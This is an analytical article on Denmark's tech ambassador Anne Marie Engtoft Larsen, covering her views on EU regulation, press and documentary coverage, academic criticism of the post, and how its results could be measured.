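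The EU was already moving towards more active support for its own industry. On 3 June, the Commission presented a package on chips, AI, cloud services, open-source software and the energy system, according to Computerworld's *EU klar med sin store suverænitets-pakke* (2026). Later that month, Computerworld's *EU’s transformation er i fuld gang* (2026) observed that demands for European solutions and more state aid were no longer peculiar French ideas, and that "Buy European" rules could affect what Danish companies purchase. Such rules could require buyers to choose a European product even if it were worse, which she had rejected in Davos.

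At some point, she was also due to discuss quantum technology and Europe's "strategic autonomy" at a workshop that Microsoft advertised. The American company thus provided the setting for a debate about relying less on foreign technology, which was consistent with her preference for keeping tech companies involved in the discussion.

### Had she changed her mind about regulation?

In Davos, she said, "We’re not going to regulate ourselves to success." This doesn't necessarily contradict her position in 2023, when she defended the EU's slow lawmaking and wanted strict safeguards for risky uses of AI, because she saw those laws as a way to protect citizens, not to make companies grow. She also said that regulation and innovation could be "paired in a beautiful way".

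She continued to defend European rules as global standards. She said ministers from the Global South had urged Europe to hold its position because it was "setting fundamental global standards" where none existed. She didn't name the ministers, and they had reasons to be polite to a European ambassador. Still, she is unlikely to have chosen this example if she had turned against regulation.

She said the Omnibus, the EU's package to simplify compliance for companies, was not going to "make or break" a European innovation as an international success. This is even clearer evidence that she did not see regulation as the main thing holding European companies back, which separates her from those who blame Brussels for Europe's weakness in technology. Her remark is also compatible with her complaint about 27 jurisdictions, because one European law can be easier for a growing company to follow than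 27 national ones.

The same drive for simplification led the EU to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. If simpler rules don't decide whether companies succeed, as her reasoning suggests, the EU has delayed the protections she wanted in return for a fairly small benefit. She did not draw this conclusion herself.

In her speech to the Danish parliament's committee in February 2024, she blamed companies that had operated for nearly two decades with few limits. In Davos, she also blamed Europe's own failure to invest. Even this wasn't entirely new, since her office had held talks about a European tech alliance between 2021 and 2023. Building European companies hadn't taken over her office's work either. In May 2026, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still described the 2024 strategy as its guide, and its list of the subjects her staff dealt with daily included AI governance,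 disinformation and platform accountability, but not the growth of European companies.

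## How did the press and critics judge the role?

Danish media covered Engtoft Larsen's appointment mainly as a story about her age and the size of her opponents. In August 2020, the broadcaster DR announced that she would be the youngest ambassador in history, and Politiken called her Denmark's new voice in Silicon Valley. Berlingske ran a headline about arm-wrestling that October, and in February 2021 Altinget ran one about taking power back. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador collected this coverage in a press list that contains only headlines, so it shows how editors presented the job but not what the articles concluded.

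Some editors were calmer. Berlingske and Kristeligt Dagblad covered the 2021 strategy under the same headline, probably from a news agency, about helping Denmark feel secure with new technology. In August 2021, Politiken ran a headline in which the tech giants said they listened to Denmark, even at the very top. That would be an improvement for the ambassador, whose predecessor had struggled to get meetings, but the companies had nothing to gain by telling a Danish newspaper that they ignored Denmark.

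Much of the best-known foreign coverage was about her predecessor, Klynge. Her office's press list includes Adam Satariano's New York Times profile "The World's First Ambassador to the Tech Industry", which is about him. Klynge had worked on reconstruction in Afghanistan and led a crisis mission in Kosovo, and he thought Silicon Valley might be his toughest posting. Monocle, in *Briefing / Global*, described him as optimistic in the summer of 2017, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. After the scandal, the big companies "acted aloof" about the problems their platforms had created. When Engtoft Larsen took over, journalists already had a story about a small country facing unfriendly tech giants, and she fitted it well.

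### The documentary Techplomacy

Susanne Kovács's 93-minute documentary *Techplomacy*, which follows Engtoft Larsen from Silicon Valley to the UN, premiered at CPH:DOX on 13 March 2026. The festival's synopsis describes her as a 33-year-old woman taking on the world's most powerful companies in "a largely unregulated digital world". She faces "immensely powerful forces that write their own rules", and under the new Trump administration "all progress is at risk of being wiped out". The synopsis ends with the question of whether a "digital Wild West" will return.

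This is promotional text, and the Danish Film Institute's *Techplomacy* repeats it almost word for word, so the institute's page isn't an independent assessment. Good Company Pictures, the production company, goes further, writing in its own *Techplomacy* that she "aims to create regulation" that can limit the power of the major companies. A Danish ambassador can't create regulation, though she can argue for it and supply arguments to the people who write it.

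The synopsis also describes her situation in 2020 better than in 2026. By the premiere, she had been in the job for more than five years and had worked from Copenhagen for most of the last three. The EU had also adopted the AI Act and its laws on large platforms. "Largely unregulated" is a strange description of the market where Danes use these companies' products, though it may still be fair for the United States.

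CPH:DOX nominated the documentary Techplomacy for its F:ACT Award, as the festival's *Susanne Kovacs* notes. It was one of two Danish films in that competition, according to the Danish Film Institute's *Danish Films at CPH:DOX 2026* (2026). The nomination is a sign of esteem, but the festival was also promoting the film. The film magazine Ekko had eight critics from several countries rate films during the festival, but they covered only the main competition, as Ekko's *Cph:Dox 2026* (2026) explains, and Techplomacy wasn't in it.

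Cineuropa's *CPH:DOX explores the use of AI in documentary filmmaking* (2026) is an independent report of a festival panel on which she appeared with two artists and filmmakers and a technologist. She said society had "outsourced our collective imagination" to a few people who resemble one another. She thought political urgency, particularly about young people on social media, was partly driving current policies. She warned that the answer was "not just about age limits or bans" but about redesigning systems for entirely different purposes. She contrasted platforms for private communication with those that maximise amplification and engagement.

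This position is more interesting than the synopsis suggests. If the trouble lies in a platform's purpose, a company can obey every rule on age checks and still cause it. But redesigning a platform around private communication could cost its owner a lot of advertising money, and it is hard to see what a Danish diplomat could offer in return.

### Did better access bring better results?

Radsch questioned Engtoft Larsen in person about business models and about whether regulation would come too late. Other critics raised their objections elsewhere, and there is no sign that anyone put them to her directly, so her answers have to come from what she said on other occasions.

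The most detailed criticism came from Adam Fejerskov and Robin May Schott of the Danish Institute for International Studies in 2021. They blamed the lack of access to company leaders, but also argued that Denmark's ambitions had been "far too broad and unrealistic". Some issues, such as cyber regulation and deterrence, clearly matter to Denmark, they argued, but are probably beyond its influence. They also disliked that the role combined putting political pressure on companies with promoting Danish companies' exports.

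They wanted the ambassador to concentrate on the inequalities that new technology makes worse. Their examples included facial recognition that fails more often for people of colour, software that marks down female job applicants, and automated welfare systems that punish poor parents. They didn't expect the companies to fix such problems voluntarily. As evidence, they cited Google's December 2020 dismissal of Timnit Gebru, who led its AI ethics team. She had objected to the censorship of a research paper on how large language models could worsen inequality and bias.

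The researchers therefore advised Denmark to stop relying on conversations with Silicon Valley's leaders. They said the ambassador should work through the ministry's existing development programmes, the EU and the UN, whose agencies collect a great deal of data about vulnerable people. They also wanted Denmark to fund research and investigative journalism that documents the harm, which would give legislators evidence to use in negotiations.

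This advice makes good use of Denmark's development money, knowledgeable partners and good reputation in the UN. It is less convincing as a way of narrowing the job. The researchers themselves called inequality "a monumental challenge", and most of their examples come from the design of commercial products, which a development programme can't change. Evidence of harm would still have to reach somebody who could make a company act.

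Engtoft Larsen's best reply is that access to headquarters takes time and had improved enough by 2023 for her staff to run the daily dialogue. Politiken's August 2021 headline supports her account. The DIIS brief appeared early in her term and was mostly an assessment of Klynge's years, so both accounts of access may be correct.

But the researchers also doubted that talking to companies would change anything that threatened their profits, and better access doesn't resolve that doubt. The successes her office named, such as Greenlandic and Faroese in Google's Play Store, were useful to Danish authorities but didn't affect the products that worried the researchers.

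Denmark followed some of their advice, though not necessarily because of the brief. Its Tech for Democracy initiative, for example, included gender-based violence facilitated by technology among its subjects. But Denmark did not separate politics from trade. According to *Responsibility*, by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, one of the office's targets for 2021 to 2023 was to contribute to ten specific export opportunities and foreign investments. The target covered only "responsible technology", which may have made combining politics and trade easier to defend.

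### Can Denmark negotiate with these companies?

Kurbalija's objection that only the EU can negotiate AI rules with companies appeared in the same 2024 Euronews article as Engtoft Larsen's interview, but the article includes no reply from her. He was right about AI rules for the internal market but slightly overstated the limits on Denmark. Euronews reported him as saying that the Lisbon Treaty leaves cybersecurity to the member states, but the treaty's exception is for national security, which is broader.

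Engtoft Larsen agreed with Kurbalija about who makes the law. She told Euronews that Denmark needed "constructive engagement" with multinational companies, to help keep the Western tech industry "on the right side of history". A year earlier, she had described diplomacy as a way to influence companies until regulation arrived. *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, calls it "a political responsibility" to set the rules for technology. Whether a country that can't make the law alone gets much from having its own tech ambassador remains in dispute.

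A Danish tech ambassador might have influence in two ways. Denmark votes on EU legislation, and an ambassador who knows the industry can help it make a better case to other governments. *KPI 2*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, reports that the office contributed "insights and perspectives" to the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms' market power. An ambassador can also ask companies for things that no law requires, and asking Google about Greenlandic needed no EU mandate.

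Kurbalija's point is more damaging to her bargaining power. She had said that the industry took governments seriously because it expected regulation, but in Europe that threat comes mostly from the EU. The EU now also has its own office in Silicon Valley, and in September 2022 a Politiken headline quoted the Danish tech ambassador as saying that Denmark had prepared the ground for it. If so, she helped create a stronger representative for Europe's general concerns. The strongest remaining case for a Danish ambassador is to raise subjects that nobody else will, such as the kingdom's small languages, and to bring information home.

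### Does an ambassador turn a company into a state?

This worry is older than her appointment. Samuelsen, the foreign minister who created the post, invited it when he told Politiken that the companies had become "a type of new nations". In February 2017, Vanian (2017) reported the plan for Fortune in *Denmark to Appoint a 'Silicon Valley Ambassador'*, a headline that continued "As If Tech Was Its Own Country".

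Angela-Gabrielle Palmer, a student at the Hertie School, a public policy university in Berlin, thought the post should concern people even before Denmark had chosen its first tech ambassador. She argued that by creating it, Denmark was telling companies they could gain a status like a nation's if they became rich enough. She compared the post with trade agreements that let companies sue states for decisions that hurt their business. She also quoted Martin Marcussen, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, who had told NPR that sending an ambassador to companies makes an "implicit claim" that they have the same status as sovereign states.

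Engtoft Larsen's point that nobody elects these companies answers part of this criticism well. She wanted a diplomat to deal with them because they had power, not because they had a right to it. The companies gained nothing legally. They have no diplomatic immunity or seat at the UN, and they remain subject to the laws of every country where they operate.

But status also depends on how governments talk, and her office's website described the companies' power as matching or even surpassing that of nation states. Bjola and Kornprobst (2025) take this change in power seriously in *Studying Tech Diplomacy*. They write that states traditionally set up embassies in one another's capitals, yet "Silicon Valley is not Washington" and states now follow the companies there. They cite a 2024 handbook chapter on tech ambassadors by Engtoft Larsen and T. Fletcher to support this. On this view, Denmark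 recognised a power that the companies already had, though Marcussen could still reply that official recognition adds a little to it.

Palmer's more practical fear was that companies would gain too much influence over public policy. The arrangement does give them a way to influence it. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador says that in its work with companies it brings "invaluable industry insights back to inform our national policies".

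However, Danish policy didn't become noticeably friendlier to the companies. According to *KPI 1*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, the office contributed to a government white paper with nine principles for relations between democracies and Big Tech, including democratic oversight and children's safety. The government also formally asked the leading platforms to be more transparent and to give researchers better access. These documents make it hard to argue that the office had come to speak for the industry, but they don't rule out industry influence, since they wouldn't include a demand that officials quietly dropped after talking to a company.

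### What can be measured?

Denmark set 21 public performance indicators for the 2021 to 2023 strategy: eight on responsibility, seven on democracy and six on security. Only one requires large tech companies to change their conduct. Nine are about things the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador "contributed" to. One of these, listed in the office's *Security*, is a dialogue between Danish authorities and the five social media platforms that Danish children use most. Others concern a catalogue, a visit by NATO and allies, and meetings with like-minded countries.

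The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador did well on indicators that it controlled. It promised at least ten reports a year on technology policy and produced about twenty cables and analyses, according to its *KPI 6*. *KPI 6* calls them "pivotal" to Danish digital policy but doesn't link any of them to a particular decision. The office's *KPI 8*, which covers publicity, lists social media, press coverage and conference appearances as achievements, including a livestreamed interview at the SXSW festival with the EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the American senator Amy Klobuchar. Some publicity is part of a diplomat's work, but it doesn't show whether she changed anyone's mind.

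The office aimed to change companies' conduct in at least five cases but names only three, so it may have missed this target or left some cases out. One of the three, Apple's faster approval of Denmark's coronavirus app, was more a favour than a change in how the company behaves.

The larger claims are harder to check because the Commission, the European Parliament and 27 governments all shaped the EU's platform laws. To know what the tech ambassador added, one would need a proposal that began in her office and ended up in the text, and the office doesn't identify one. *Tech for Democracy* is also weak evidence. It records that everyone involved found the process "promising and credible" and thought it must not end, but it is the initiative's own report, and those people had chosen to take part.

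"We'll never win the fight with the big tech companies," Klynge told VentureBeat in *Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy* (2019). He proposed a more modest test of his work, which was how many more countries and companies joined the conversation. Engtoft Larsen's office did well on this measure. *KPI 10*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, reports that the office formalised a network of cyber and tech ambassadors from more than 20 countries in 2022. But Klynge wanted allies because Denmark was too weak alone, so the network is only a means of influencing companies.

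Verdict assessed the tech ambassador post favorably in October 2021. It said that Denmark, like every other country, had failed to regulate Big Tech as it wished, but that it had an outsized role in the debate. It cited a declaration with France on Europe's digital future and Denmark's work at the UN Human Rights Council. Verdict also wrote that many demands in the Danish white paper were still far from being met, since Facebook was neglecting young users and Amazon and Google were avoiding tax.

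Verdict also found that the number and value of deals in Danish technology, media and telecoms rose between 2017 and 2020, though it admitted that a causal link was difficult to draw. Investment in technology may have been growing in similar countries too, so without a comparison the figures are very weak evidence of the ambassador's effect.

Academic work hasn't filled this gap. *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026), an article in the Russian journal Baltic Region, compares the mandates of the Danish and Swedish ambassadors but not what either achieved. Sweden's ambassador for cyber and digital affairs works inside the foreign ministry's security department and has no offices abroad, and the article concludes that Denmark gave its ambassador wider powers. It also wrongly gives Engtoft Larsen's name as "Mette Mølgaard".

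Bjola and Kornprobst count more than two dozen countries that have appointed tech diplomats since 2017. This is some evidence that other foreign ministries found the idea useful, but they adapted it to different purposes, with Australia, Finland and Germany concentrating on cyber affairs while Austria and Saudi Arabia look for business and investment in Silicon Valley. DiploFoundation's *Tech Diplomacy Practice in Bay Area* (2023) found that neither academics nor diplomats had an established definition of tech diplomacy, so it isn't clear which of these countries copied Denmark.

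Bjola and Kornprobst leave open how far agreements in tech diplomacy have a lasting effect. A comparison with Sweden could help answer this for Denmark. If both countries took similar complaints to the same companies, and Denmark got quicker or better results, that would be much stronger evidence for having a tech ambassador than any of the 21 indicators.
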